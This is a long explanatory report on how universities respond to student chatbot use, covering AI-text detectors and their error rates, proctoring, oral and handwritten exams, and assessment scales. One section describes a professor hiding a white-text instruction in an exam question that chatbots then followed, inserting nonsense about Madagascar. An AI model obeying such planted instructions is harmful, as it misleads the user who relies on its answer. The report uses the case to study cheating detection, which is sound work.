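A detector scores a piece of text and flags it if the score passes a threshold. With a higher threshold, it wrongly flags fewer honest writers but misses more AI text.

Some detectors rely partly on how predictable the words are, because chatbots tend to choose likelier words than people do. After "the cat sat on the", for example, "mat" is much more likely than "neutrino". Other detectors are models trained on large collections of human and AI writing. Both kinds measure the style of the wording, so they cannot identify who typed it and are no use for a multiple-choice exam.

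Early AI detectors were poor. OpenAI withdrew its own, which recognised only 26% of AI text. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reports that seven early detectors wrongly flagged more than half of a set of essays written for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, but almost none of the essays by American 13- and 14-year-olds. Writers with a smaller vocabulary tend to use more predictable words, which probably explains much of the difference.

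The leading commercial products, Pangram and GPTZero, have done far better in recent tests. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested detectors on 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, novels and reviews, and on AI versions of them. The research group Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions on blogs, fiction and scientific writing. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) used abstracts of published papers. Isley and colleagues ran both detectors on applications from before ChatGPT, so almost any flag would be a mistake.

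| Test | Human writing wrongly flagged | AI writing missed |
|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | Pangram: close to 0% | Pangram: close to 0% |
| Epoch AI, simple prompts | Pangram and GPTZero: 0 of 495 passages | Pangram: 0%; GPTZero: 1% |
| Isley and colleagues | Pangram: 0.3% of applicants; GPTZero: 0.8% | Unknown |
| Karr and colleagues, 2013–15 papers | Both: 0 of 306 abstracts | Pangram: 3%; GPTZero: 16% |

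The last figure in the table is for abstracts that AI wrote from scratch, using the rest of the paper.

These are good results, but even with zero errors in 495 passages, the true error rate could be as high as about 0.6% if the passages were independent. Epoch AI found that the three detectors it tested missed 10% to 18% of AI passages in a harder condition. None of the four tests used exam scripts.

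One detector's accuracy is also a poor guide to another's. The Becker Friedman Institute's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a summary of Jabarian and Imas's study, reports that open-source detectors misclassified up to 78% of human text. In *Counterargument for Critical Thinking as Judged by AI and Humans* (2026), researchers ran 36 student texts through two popular checkers, Grammarly's and ZeroGPT. The two scores for the same text differed by 26 percentage points on average, and by almost 80 in one case, so a lecturer's result could depend heavily on which checker they used.

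A second detector is only a partial safeguard. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared Pangram with GPTZero on 1,000 articles, and the two detectors disagreed on 118. Even when two detectors agree, both may be wrong because of the same feature of the writer's style.

### Non-native writers and edited text

Some detectors are still biased against non-native writers. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) tested 13 publicly available detectors on manuscripts that non-native speakers had sent to a professional editing service. The share of pre-2023 documents wrongly flagged ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the detector.

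The researchers also compared each manuscript with a version corrected by a human editor. Editing raised one detector's false-positive rate from 25% to 32% and lowered another's from 17% to 8%, although the author and the content stayed the same. One of the researchers works for the editing company, and they tested no commercial detectors. Isley and colleagues found no sign that GPTZero made more mistakes on international applicants' writing. So the bias isn't inevitable, but a university should test the detector it plans to use on its own students' writing from before ChatGPT.

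AI editing is a bigger problem for the commercial detectors. Karr and colleagues had a chatbot rewrite human-written abstracts to improve the prose. Pangram flagged 64% of the rewritten abstracts from the 2013–15 papers, and GPTZero flagged 38%. For papers from 2023–25, the figures were 80% and 49%.

Whether those flags count as errors depends on the course's rules. Some courses would forbid the rewriting, which went further than fixing grammar. But where a course allows students to improve their English with AI, a detector could flag a large share of the students who do so. It would also miss some students who cheat, because both detectors missed more than 96% of the AI text that Karr and colleagues had deliberately disguised.

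Karr and colleagues also warn of higher flag rates outside science and engineering. Among unaltered abstracts from 2023–25, Pangram flagged 27% in theology and 2% in chemistry. It flagged none of the 74 theology abstracts from 2013–15, so a likelier explanation than unfair detection is that more theologians than chemists now use AI to write their abstracts.

### How many flags are wrong?

A detector's false-positive rate is the share of honest students it flags, which can differ from the share of flagged students who are honest. Suppose 1,000 students hand in essays and 200 of them used a chatbot to write theirs. A detector that catches 80% of the AI essays and wrongly flags 2% of the honest ones would flag 160 chatbot users (80% of 200) and 16 honest students (2% of 800), so one in eleven of the flagged students would be innocent.

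If fewer students cheat, there are fewer correct flags but slightly more wrong ones:

| AI-written essays per 1,000 | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 160 | 16 | 9% |
| 50 | 40 | 19 | 32% |
| 10 | 8 | About 20 | 71% |

The same flag for chatbot use is fairly strong evidence in a class where cheating is common but poor evidence where it is rare, and the examiner usually doesn't know how common it is.

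Jabarian and Imas suggest that institutions decide what false-positive rate they can accept, then set the detector's threshold to stay below it. They recommend a cautious limit for education, and found that only Pangram could meet a limit of 0.5% without missing much more AI text. At that limit, the share of flags that are wrong in the example falls from 9% to about 2% when 200 students cheat, and from 71% to 38% when ten do.

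But at that rate, an honest student who hands in 40 essays would have about an 18% chance of at least one false flag, if the errors were independent. They probably aren't, because a student whose natural style resembles a chatbot's might be flagged repeatedly while most classmates never are. A misconduct panel could easily mistake the second flag for confirmation of the first.

### Hidden instructions in exam questions

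Jason Gibson, a history professor at Alcorn State University in Mississippi, set a trap for chatbot users in a midterm in summer 2026. Part of the exam was an online discussion post comparing the Industrial Revolution with today's technology. Gibson added an instruction, in white text on a white background, to mention Madagascar in a way that made no sense. Students reading the page normally wouldn't see it, but anyone who copied the whole question into a chatbot would copy it too.

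Of 35 students in two classes, 32 handed in answers that mentioned Madagascar, and Gibson failed them on that part of the exam. One answer contained the sentence "Madagascar floats sideways through the afternoon", according to TechSpot's *Professor's invisible prompt trap catches 32 students cheating on their midterm* (2026). The Daily Wire reports that students in Gibson's class could ask to use AI, and that none of the 32 had asked.

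Gibson invited them to contest the result. Fisher (2026), in *University professor catches 31 out of 35 students using AI on midterm*, reports that two did and one succeeded. Her screen was in dark mode, which made the white text visible, and she had followed it because she thought it was part of the question. (AfroTech has this the wrong way round, saying that dark mode hid the text from her.)

A sentence about Madagascar floating sideways is strong evidence that a student submitted a chatbot's answer without reading it, and much better evidence than a detector score, because hardly anyone would write that by chance. But the trap doesn't show whether a student saw the instruction, and the successful appeal was based entirely on that point.

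The trap also caught one student who was probably honest. If the other 31 all used a chatbot, at most four students in the two classes wrote their own answers, including this one. That is too few to estimate an error rate. Gibson corrected the mistake, but a quieter student might not have appealed.

Other honest students could be caught in the same way. A commenter quoted in The Daily Dot's *Professor Says Hidden Word in Test Caught Students Using AI* (2026) used to copy the whole prompt into a document before starting work, which would have revealed the hidden text. A blind student's screen reader may read white text aloud with the rest of the question. An examiner who uses a trap should at least check for these possibilities and ask the student before deducting marks.

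The outlet couldn't verify Gibson's account independently, and 32 out of 35 is weak evidence about other courses. SuperTalk reports that Gibson doesn't plan to use the trick again and mainly wanted to let students know that their AI use was obvious.

Examiners can also set a subtler trap, without hidden text, by choosing questions to which particular chatbots tend to give recognisable answers that students rarely would. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026) calculates that one such assignment would catch at least 95% of blind copying from the chatbots it was designed for and flag fewer than 8 in 10,000 honest students. Even if only 1% of students copied, at least 93% of flags would be correct.

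That figure depends heavily on a teacher's estimates of how often genuine students would give the same answers. Under more cautious assumptions, the share of flags guaranteed to be correct falls from 93% to 32%. The assignment was also poor at detecting copying from two models it wasn't designed for, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Nano. Catching 95% of copying from those models would mean also flagging about 26% of genuine students.

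### Drafting histories and interviews

Many word processors save earlier versions of a document. A version history that shows an essay growing over two weeks, with false starts and rearranged paragraphs, supports a student's claim to have written it. If 1,500 words appear at once, the examiner has a reason to ask where they came from. The student may have written them in another program, so the history alone shouldn't decide the case. It also doesn't show who had the ideas. At Purdue, staff reviewed the saved versions of students' programs by hand before flagging anyone.

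Drafting records are most useful when a course asks for them at the start, because students can't later recreate notes they didn't keep. Karr and colleagues recommend considering drafts together with the student's explanation of the work and any AI use the student has disclosed.

In an interview, an examiner can ask why the student chose a method, or what would change if one assumption were different. This tests what the student understands now, but doesn't prove who wrote the essay. A student who wrote it may freeze or have forgotten the details, and one who used a chatbot may have studied its answer.

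Still, a follow-up interview could remove most of the false accusations in the earlier example. Suppose 70% of the students who handed in AI essays can't explain them, and 10% of honest students also do badly because they are nervous. Of the 176 flagged students, 112 AI users and one or two honest students would fail the interview. About 14 honest students would be cleared, along with 48 AI users. These rates are invented, and a university would need to measure its own.

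Examiners can sometimes confirm a suspicion by asking the student. In the study of 36 student texts, a subject expert identified one as largely or wholly AI-generated, and the student admitted it.

### What should count as proof?

Many universities decide misconduct cases on the balance of probabilities, which means a panel must think it more likely than not that the student broke the rules. Some ask for stronger evidence, particularly when a student could be expelled.

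Under the balance of probabilities, a panel that relies on a detector's flag alone can find innocent students guilty. In the class where 200 out of 1,000 students cheated, 91% of flags are correct, so each flagged student is "more likely than not" to have cheated. The panel would find all 176 guilty, including the 16 who did nothing wrong. In the class with ten cheats, the same flag would not meet the standard. A student's guilt shouldn't depend on a panel's guess about how many classmates cheated, so the panel needs evidence about that student's own work.

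An appeal is useful only if the student has something specific to answer. The student at Alcorn State could explain how she came to write about Madagascar. A student facing a score of 87% can't do that, because the score doesn't identify anything they did. A suspicious fall in marks between two exams, like the one at Brown, has the same problem. A fair procedure would show students the evidence, let them bring drafts and notes, and have someone other than the accuser decide.

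Some universities have stopped using detectors. In August 2023, Vanderbilt University in Tennessee switched off the one supplied by Turnitin, whose software many universities use to collect and check essays. Vanderbilt pointed out that a 1% error rate would have wrongly flagged about 750 of the 75,000 papers it had submitted the year before. Australian Catholic University dropped the same tool in March 2025. The ABC, Australia's public broadcaster, later reported that the university had dismissed about a quarter of its 2024 misconduct referrals after investigating them. The students in those cases had still spent weeks or months under suspicion.

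### Should universities use detectors at all?

The best argument for detectors is that teachers will suspect students anyway. The admissions officers in Isley and colleagues' experiment gave lower ratings to essays they thought were AI-written, even after the researchers controlled for writing quality and the detector's classification. Some honest applicants probably receive lower ratings this way without ever being accused. The leading detectors wrongly flag far fewer human-written essays than those officers would have, so a conservative one could help a marker decide which scripts to check further and which suspicions to drop.

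A detector's flag may influence the person reviewing it. A reviewer who already believes that a student cheated may take ordinary hesitation in the interview as a sign of guilt. Detectors also catch careless users more easily than careful ones. The companies change their products without notice, so test results from June may not apply in December. In 2023, GPTZero's makers said its results "should not be used to punish students".

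Using a good detector to prompt a review seems defensible if the university has tested it on its own students' older work, set a very low false-positive rate and banned AI editing as well as AI writing. Staff also need time to read the drafts and talk to the student. A department that can't provide that time would do better without a detector, because in practice staff would decide the case by the score.

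## How well do supervised, handwritten and oral exams work as a response, and what do they cost?

Examiners can't reliably spot a chatbot's answers, but they can try to keep chatbots out of the exam. Supervising students in a room and questioning them face to face both do this fairly well. However, these methods take a lot of staff time, and smart glasses are making exam rooms less secure.

The evidence is about exams, not homework. Most of it is institutions' decisions and teachers' accounts of their own courses, and very little measures how much cheating a change prevented.

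### Which institutions have changed their rules?

Since 1893, Princeton students had taken exams with no supervisor, under an honour code that required them to report any cheating they saw. *After 133 Years, Princeton Is Going Back to Proctoring Exams* (Bonette, 2026) reports that the faculty voted on 11 May 2026, with one member against, to supervise all in-class exams from 1 July. Michael Gordin, the dean who prepared the proposal, argued that AI had made cheating easier and that small devices had made it harder for classmates to notice. University leaders also said students feared doxing (having their private details published online), according to WHYY's *Princeton ends century-old tradition of unsupervised exams amid AI concerns*.

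Princeton's supervisors "will not interfere with the students", according to the rule quoted by AACRAO, an American association of university registrars. If they suspect cheating, they write down what they saw and report it to the student-run Honor Committee.

Students were more divided than the faculty. A student government representative surveyed 806 students and found that 50.1% supported supervision and 44.9% opposed it. Even if the sample was random, that lead could be due to chance.

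Stanford made a more limited change. Stanford University's *Faculty Senate votes to allow proctoring, amend Open Access Policy* (2026) reports a unanimous vote in April to permit supervision, which the university had historically forbidden. Stanford University's *Updates to Stanford’s Policy on Proctoring* gives the starting date as 1 September 2026 and leaves the choice to departments and instructors. Instructors in a pilot that had been running since 2024 said that supervision helped them assess students and reduced students' frustration, but these are opinions rather than a comparison of how much cheating occurred with and without supervision.

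Since March 2026, the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA) has also required students to take its scheduled professional exams at a centre, unless their country doesn't have one. It stopped selling remote sittings of its on-demand exams in most countries on 4 November 2025, although students could still use any they had already bought. Its sustainability diploma is still available remotely everywhere.

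City AM's *Accountancy body reverts to in-person exams over AI cheating fears* reports that ACCA will allow online exams only in "exceptional circumstances". The exception depends on the country, not on a student's individual case. City AM attributes the decision to AI tools, while ACCA's notice to students mentions evolving technology in general.

The Law School Admission Council moved almost all takers of the LSAT, an entrance test for American law schools, into test centres from August 2026. But ABA Journal's *LSAT moves to in-person testing in August after China cheating scandal* connects the decision with cheating in mainland China, so the move is weak evidence of a response to chatbots.

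### How much of the return to exams is policy?

In November 2026 the Office for Students, England's university regulator, urged universities to consider in-person and closed-book exams, according to Times Higher Education's *OfS pushes in-person exams to ‘protect sector’s reputation’* (2026). According to the Guardian's summary, institutions "should return to traditional exams and in-person presentations". Rust (2026), in *Don’t throw the formative baby out with the AI-tainted bathwater*, objects that protecting the integrity of assessment doesn't require scrapping coursework.

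Rust's reading is closer to what the regulator's director of strategy wrote. In *Making AI work for students*, Fleming and Harrison-Graves (2026) say that effective assessment will "often" need forms that prevent AI use, such as performances and practical tests as well as exams.

The advice draws on conversations with more than 300 people from at least 127 institutions, including 91 students or student representatives. Such conversations are a reasonable way to find out what worries universities, but they can't show which kind of exam works best. McVitty (2026), in *OfS and Advance HE assess the state of the sector for AI*, complains that universities already know what they should achieve and need more help with how to achieve it, while they have little money to spend on it.

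Many British universities were still using unsupervised online exams in 2024. In *Widespread use of summative online unsupervised remote (SOUR) examinations*, Newton and Draper used freedom-of-information requests to measure how common they were. Times Higher Education's *Ban all remote unsupervised tests ‘immediately’, urges report* (2026) reports the results of a later study by Newton for the think tank Policy Exchange. Of the 120 universities that received requests in 2024, 78% relied on remote online exams for marks that counted. Only 10% of universities supervised all such exams online, and 70% planned to keep using unsupervised ones. Some may have changed their plans since then.

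The return to handwritten and oral exams seems to be a matter of individual choice. Alleyne (2025), in *Colleges Turn to Oral and Handwritten Exams as AI Disrupts Assessments*, describes "some instructors" going back to paper exam booklets. Times Higher Education's *Business schools bring back oral defences as student AI use rises* (2026) reports that deans are experimenting with different methods. Neither article gives the number of universities that have adopted a rule on such exams.

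Even without a university policy, a teacher can shift the weight of a course onto exams. *Berkley Professor stops grading homework over AI* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that Richard Borcherds, a mathematician at the University of California, Berkeley, now gives credit for homework handed in on time, whether or not the answers are right. Borcherds argues that marking for correctness rewards students for using AI and penalises honest ones. The homework can still be useful practice, but its marks are very weak evidence of mathematical ability, which has to be judged in some other way.

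### How secure is an exam room?

Supervision has not kept every device out. In the English school exams that Ofqual regulates, phones and other smart devices have been the most common category of student cheating in every summer series since 2018, four years before ChatGPT. Ofqual's *Thousands of students risk their qualifications by taking phones into exam hall* (2026) reports that 545 of the 2,225 cases in summer 2025 led to disqualification. A hidden phone, which in 2018 might have helped a student look up a formula, can now work out the whole answer.

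Staff can reduce the risk by checking identity cards, banning bags at desks and searching nearby toilets for hidden notes. Glasses with a hidden display are harder to deal with, and the column in University Affairs quotes Susan Elaine Eaton and colleagues, who argue that they make traditional supervision "obsolete".

A supervised room probably still stops most casual chatbot use, although nobody in these accounts has measured how much, so "obsolete" is too strong a word for supervised exams. Staff can inspect glasses at the door, and a student with smart glasses still has to get the question into the device. But if half of 300 students wear glasses and each check takes 20 seconds, one person would need 50 minutes. Staff would also have to recognise smart glasses, and they can't simply confiscate a student's only prescription pair.

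Supervision also needs rooms. When Stanford's senate discussed its new policy, some faculty asked how it would work given limited classroom sizes and how it would accommodate students who need adjustments. The university is considering evening exams and wants more disabled students to use a central testing centre. Jennifer Schwartz Poehlmann, who helped lead the pilot and teaches very large courses, called supervision "a huge ask on faculty right now".

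Timed exams may also disadvantage students with anxiety, language barriers or other learning needs, as Elkhodr, who teaches information technology at CQUniversity in Australia, argues in Future Campus' *AI Era Must Not Become Excuse to Default to Low Tech Exams*. This is plausible, but the article is an opinion piece and includes no estimate of how many marks those students lose.

Take-home exams also harm some students. An anxious student who follows the rules may be less nervous at home but still rank below classmates who had a chatbot write their answers. Extra time and a quiet room can reduce some of the harm of a supervised exam, but an honest student at home can't do anything about classmates who cheat.

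### Why are exam bodies giving up on remote supervision?

A remote supervisor sees only what the camera and the software pick up. Lockdown software can block other tabs and programs on a student's computer, but it can't stop the student from photographing the screen with a phone held out of view.

LSAT figures suggest that remote exams cause more security concerns than exams in test centres. Krinsky, an executive at the council that runs the test, writes in *Evolving How We Deliver the LSAT to Increase Test Security* that remote test-takers make up about 40% of the total but more than half of those whose scores the council holds back. If so, they are at least one and a half times as likely as people in centres to have a score held. That doesn't prove that they cheat more, because a bad internet connection or someone walking through the room could also look suspicious. Few people can't finish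 the test because of a problem, but most of those who can't are also remote.

Krinsky admits that test centres are "not a panacea", and they are a problem for people who can't reach one. The LSAT still allows remote testing, with live human supervision, for people who live more than 180 miles from a centre and for some whose approved medical adjustments a centre can't provide. ACCA instead promises to meet students' support needs inside its centres. That closes a possible loophole, but it may not help a student whose main difficulty is travelling while ill.

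The e-Assessment Association's *AI has exposed weaknesses in university assessment* accepts that remote exams without effective safeguards are vulnerable, but opposes "turning back the clock". The association represents the digital assessment industry, so it has an interest in universities continuing to buy digital exams. Still, it has a point, because an exam can be digital without being remote. Students can type their answers on university computers with no internet connection, as the offline group at Corvinus did, while someone supervises.

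### Is handwriting worth bringing back?

Handwriting adds little security by itself. A student can copy a chatbot's answer by hand, and at Wenzhou-Kean University handwritten homework predicted exam marks no better than online homework did. Handwritten exams are secure because students work without devices and under supervision.

Paper is cheap and doesn't need an internet connection, but it's a poor way to test skills that people normally use a computer for, such as writing a program and running it to find the mistakes. In an essay exam, students who write slowly or are used to rearranging paragraphs on a screen may lose marks for reasons unrelated to their ability in the subject. Someone with a hand injury or severe dyslexia may need to type, so most universities that switch to paper will still need some computers.

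Letting some students type while others write by hand can create a different kind of unfairness. In 1994, Donald Powers and colleagues had the same essays marked in both forms, and the typed versions received lower scores. The study was small, and markers today are much more used to typed work. But a department that allows both could easily check its own markers by having a few handwritten scripts typed up and marked again.

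### Three kinds of oral exam

In a viva, an examiner questions a student about a subject or a piece of work. An interactive oral is closer to a conversation in a realistic situation, such as advising a client, according to guidance by Havery, Goldsmith and Wilson from the University of Technology Sydney. A short oral check accompanies written work and may last only a few minutes. Steve Baule, an education professor quoted in the University Affairs column, suggests asking students to summarise their argument in two minutes or justify a decision they made.

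All three make it difficult to hand in work without understanding it but, like an interview in a misconduct case, they don't prove who wrote it. That may be acceptable in a course meant to teach the subject matter, but in a course meant to teach writing, an oral exam doesn't test the skill being taught.

In the University of Sydney's *‘Tell me what you learned’*, teachers at the business school describe two cases there that show how this works in practice.

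In the first, students get a case study about a management problem, such as whether to make remote workers return to the office. They prepare recommendations using only the assigned readings and present them to an examiner in a private session of 10 to 15 minutes. The examiner then asks questions from a bank, such as how the findings in one reading support a recommendation. Each student gets a different set of questions, so asking a friend who went first is less useful. The teachers record the sessions so that others can check the marks.

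In the second case, each student has five minutes to explain how they would use a data tool to investigate a staffing question. The examiner then asks two or three follow-up questions, including one to clarify something the student said and one about a related idea they left out. Teammates are in the room, so those who go later can hear what the examiner tends to ask. Some students may also find it harder to admit confusion in front of their friends.

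Students can use AI to prepare for both handwritten and oral exams. If they expect an examiner to ask about the readings, they have a reason to check beforehand whether a chatbot has invented a reference.

The teachers report that appeals fell and that students agreed more strongly that the assessment "challenged" them to learn. They consider the method fair to students whose first language isn't English, because an examiner can ask what they meant instead of marking down an unclear sentence. These signs are encouraging, but they come from the people who designed the assessment, and the course had no comparison group. Fewer appeals might only mean that students find it harder to dispute a conversation than a written comment.

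### Are oral marks reliable and fair?

A five-minute oral exam covers very little of a course. Suppose a student can answer 70% of the questions an examiner might ask, and passes by getting more than half of those actually asked right. This student has about a 22% chance of failing through bad luck if asked three questions, and a 5% chance if asked 15. A student who can answer only 40% has a 35% chance of passing with three questions, and a 21% chance with 15.

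Real examiners can give partial credit and ask follow-up questions, so an oral exam may do better than this calculation suggests. The calculation is still a good reason not to let three questions decide whether someone passes a course. A short oral exam is safer as one part of a mark, or as a check that leads to a longer conversation when a student can't explain their work.

Examiners can also mark a written script without knowing whose it is, but in an oral exam they see and hear the student, so accent, confidence or race might influence the mark. A student who stammers, has a hearing impairment or freezes under direct questioning may have trouble showing what they know.

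In 2013 Aneez Esmail and Chris Roberts analysed the results of 5,095 doctors taking the exam to become a general practitioner in the United Kingdom. In the clinical skills part, examiners watched doctors consult with actors playing patients, so it wasn't a conventional viva. Among doctors trained in Britain, those from ethnic minorities had about three and a half times the odds of failing this part at the first attempt as white doctors, even after adjusting for their scores on a computer-marked knowledge test. The study couldn't establish whether the gap reflected bias or differences in consultation skills that the knowledge test didn't measure.

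A smaller 2012 study by Mark Huxham and colleagues is more reassuring. They randomly assigned 99 biology students to answer the same questions orally or in writing. The oral group scored higher, and the researchers found no evidence that particular groups of students did worse in oral exams. However, students were more nervous about oral exams, and 99 students are too few to rule out a moderate disadvantage for a small minority.

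A second examiner, a fixed marking scheme and recordings make bias in oral exams easier to notice, but they don't remove it. Two examiners can share a prejudice, and a second marker listening to a recording still hears the student's accent.

### How much staff time does an oral exam take?

Giving 300 students a 15-minute oral exam each takes one examiner 75 hours. With two examiners in each exam, the total is 150 staff hours, or 200 if there are five minutes between students. These totals exclude writing questions, arranging the timetable and checking the marks.

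This is possible because written exams need marking. The table compares formats assuming a written script takes 20 minutes to mark, one person can supervise 50 students, and examiners mark orals on the spot.

| Assessment of 300 students | Supervision or questioning | Marking scripts | Total staff hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-hour written exam | 18 | 100 | 118 |
| 15-minute oral, one examiner | 75 | 0 | 75 |
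| 15-minute oral, two examiners | 150 | 0 | 150 |
| Essay plus a five-minute oral check, one examiner | 25 | 100 | 125 |

On these assumptions, a single-examiner oral is the cheapest. This fits the Sydney teachers' experience that orals took about as long as marking written assignments. Their classes had 50 to 115 students, so the largest would have needed about 29 hours at 15 minutes per student. But a multiple-choice exam takes almost no time to mark, so a department that replaces one with orals would need far more staff.

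Finding enough qualified examiners who are free at the same time may be harder than finding the staff hours. A postgraduate can supervise an exam hall without knowing the subject, but an oral examiner has to recognise a half-right answer and think of a good follow-up question. One pair of examiners would need nearly 11 seven-hour days to see all 300 students, and by then students would have passed on the questions. Five pairs could finish in just over two days, but they might not mark to the same standard.

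### Can AI conduct the exam?

The number of examiners would no longer limit oral exams if a program asked the questions. Panos Ipeirotis and Konstantinos Rizakos tried this at New York University in late 2025. A voice agent questioned 36 students for an average of 25 minutes each about their projects and a case from the course, and three language models graded the transcripts. The computing cost about $15, or 42 cents a student. Having two people examine each student would have taken 30 staff hours in total.

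Only 13% of students preferred the AI oral exam, while 57% would have preferred a traditional written exam, and 83% found the oral more stressful than a written exam. Some complained that the agent had a severe tone or asked several questions at once. Even so, about 70% agreed that the exam tested what they really understood.

The $15 doesn't include the time teachers spent designing the exam or checking the results. A student who takes an AI-run oral exam at home could also have another chatbot listen to the questions and display answers. Holding the exam in a supervised room would address this. It would require more rooms, but the supervisor wouldn't need to know the subject.

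### Can chatbot companies switch off the answers?

Chinese companies have restricted their chatbots during the gaokao, the national university entrance exam. Fortune (2025) reports that Alibaba's Qwen, Tencent's Yuanbao and Moonshot's Kimi suspended photo recognition during exam hours in June 2025. According to Arab Times, users of ByteDance's Doubao were told that question answering was suspended, and DeepSeek announced that its service was unavailable. In May 2026 a Doubao representative said the app would stay available during that year's exam but would again suspend solving problems from photographs (City News Service, *AI Platforms to Restrict Exam Assistance Features During Gaokao*, 2026).

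The gaokao is unusually well suited to a shutdown of chatbot features because students across the country take it at known times and a few companies supply most of the popular chatbots. Exam halls already forbid phones, so the shutdown is a second barrier for a student who smuggles one in. Blocking photos makes sense because a student can take one in a second, whereas typing out a long geometry problem under a desk is slow and risky.

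Students can still get around the shutdown. If a company blocks only photographs, a student can type the question. A student might also use a foreign chatbot or run a downloaded model on their own device, which no company can switch off. The shutdown also affects everyone else, including people who want to photograph a menu or a form. None of the reports states how much cheating it prevented.

Universities can't easily copy the idea. Their exams take place at different times throughout the year, so a company that switched off photo features during every university exam would have to keep them off almost permanently. The company also has no good way to tell whether a photographed physics problem comes from an exam or from homework.

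### Do supervised exams just reward good memories?

Critics often say that exams reward recall under pressure. Elkhodr argues that graduates will consult evidence and other people, revise their work and use AI in their jobs, none of which a traditional closed-book exam allows. Kelly Coate, provost of Richmond American University London, told Times Higher Education in *Returning to in-person exams ‘the worst thing we could do’* (2026) that pushing for a return to in-person assessment would be a mistake.

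Some recall is worth testing. A nurse who has to look up every drug may not notice that a dose is ten times too high. Preparing for a closed-book exam also gives students retrieval practice.

A supervised exam doesn't have to test recall. The supervisor controls who does the work and what help they get, but the examiner can still hand out a formula sheet, readings or data. Peter Turchi, a former aerospace engineering professor who commented on Bonette's article, used to give large classes open-book exams so that students who were better at memorizing complicated formulas had no advantage. An examiner could also print a chatbot's flawed answer and ask students to find and correct the mistakes, which would test the kind of judgement Elkhodr wants without letting anyone use a chatbot.

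Students still feel pressure in an exam that doesn't require them to memorize material. More time helps, and an exam designed to take two hours could allow three. But an exam of that length can't show whether a student can spend six weeks on a research question, abandon a bad idea and start again. A course that teaches research still needs students to do some of it unsupervised, perhaps with a conversation about it at the end.

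## How are institutions rebuilding assessment where AI is allowed or cannot be excluded?

Some universities have stopped trying to keep chatbots out of essays and projects. They let students use AI for most coursework, then check what students know in a smaller number of supervised tasks. The University of Sydney now divides all its assessments into these two groups, and Australia's higher education regulator has commissioned guidance on doing something similar across a whole degree.

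The idea makes sense, but there is very little evidence on how well it works. Most of that evidence is about coursework, although Sydney's rules also cover exams.

### Changing the rules or changing the task

Corbin, Dawson and Liu (2025), in *Talk is cheap*, distinguish discursive changes to assessment, which rely entirely on instructions that students are free to ignore, from structural changes, which alter the task itself. Adding "You may use AI to plan this essay but not to write it" to last year's assignment is a discursive change. A student who ignores the instruction hands in the same kind of document as one who follows it. Having students write part of the essay in a supervised class is a structural change, because the lecturer no longer has to trust them to follow the rule for that part.

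Many universities use traffic-light schemes, in which red means no AI, amber means some and green means any. Corbin and colleagues object that these schemes create an "enforcement illusion", because they look like road signals but lack the enforcement behind them. A student who has a chatbot write an essay at home faces nothing like the traffic cameras and risk of a crash that deter drivers from running red lights. Amber is the hardest colour to enforce, because a marker can't tell from the finished essay whether a chatbot suggested the outline or wrote a paragraph.

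Carrigan (2026), in *We need structural changes to assessment rather than discursive changes*, thinks this undervalues clear rules. Many students want to learn and to stay out of trouble, and clear rules show them how. Rules also give staff and students a way to talk about AI, and make misconduct procedures more precise. Carrigan, who has run a large postgraduate programme, also doubts that, in big classes, universities can assess how students work. They would need digital platforms to manage it, and those platforms would bring back the security problem.

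Both arguments can be right, because a clear rule may help an honest student learn more without making the marks any easier to trust.

### The AI Assessment Scale

The best-known set of rules is the AI Assessment Scale, which teachers use to tell students how much AI a task allows. It was published in 2023 and revised a year later (Perkins, Roe and Furze, 2024, *The AI Assessment Scale Revisited*). According to *Structuring Transparency* (2026), it exists in more than thirty languages.

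| Level | Original scale | Revised scale |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No AI | No AI, in a supervised setting |
| 2 | AI for ideas and structure | AI for planning |
| 3 | AI for editing only | AI helps complete the task, including drafting |
| 4 | AI does parts of the task and the student evaluates them | Full AI |
| 5 | Full AI | Exploration: students and teachers devise new uses of AI |

Level 3 of the original scale allowed students to have AI edit their work but not add to it, and required them to attach their unedited version as an appendix. A student could easily fake the appendix by asking a chatbot for a clumsy draft as well as a polished one. The revised scale drops the appendix because nobody could verify it, and replaces the traffic-light colours with neutral ones.

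Danny Liu and Adam Bridgeman, who developed Sydney's system, argued that there is no workable middle ground between supervised tasks and tasks where students may use any AI. Perkins and colleagues accept that teachers can't control AI in unsupervised work, but reply that the scale is meant to help teachers talk to students and redesign tasks, and that five levels are clearer than two broad categories. Furze (2025) writes in *How (not) to use the AIAS* that asking students to stop at Level 2 and hoping that they do provides no security. Furze recommends choosing a level first, then changing the instructions, the evidence students hand in and the marking criteria to fit it.

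This reply concedes the main point about security. In unsupervised work, the middle levels describe how a teacher would like students to work, and the mark has to make sense even if students work differently.

One of the scale's own examples doesn't quite do this. Film students plan a documentary with AI's help and submit a storyboard worth 25% of the grade, with the film worth 75%. Perkins and colleagues say the teacher can validly judge the students' planning whether or not the students used AI. But a chatbot can propose a sequence of shots, so the teacher would still need to ask students to explain their choices, such as why a close-up comes before an interview.

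### What happened in the Vietnamese pilot

*The AI Assessment Scale (AIAS) in action* (Furze, Perkins and colleagues, 2024) describes a pilot of the original scale at British University Vietnam, a private university with about 2,500 students, most of whom study in a second language. The university banned AI in written work in January 2023 and introduced the scale that October. Level 3 became the standard for take-home work, partly because teachers could adopt it without fully redesigning their tasks.

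| Semester starting | Submissions | AI misconduct cases | Share of submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | 1,722 | 112 | 6.50% |
| April 2023 | 5,255 | 86 | 1.64% |
| July 2023 | 1,576 | 4 | 0.25% |
| October 2023 (scale introduced) | 3,996 | 0 | 0.00% |
| January 2024 | 4,159 | 4 | 0.10% |

Furze and colleagues report a significant reduction in AI misconduct, but nearly all of it happened before the scale existed. They attribute the earlier fall to students becoming more aware of the penalties. The October figure is also hard to compare with the others, because the university had just begun to allow some of the conduct it used to count as misconduct, and markers could now lower a mark instead of reporting a case.

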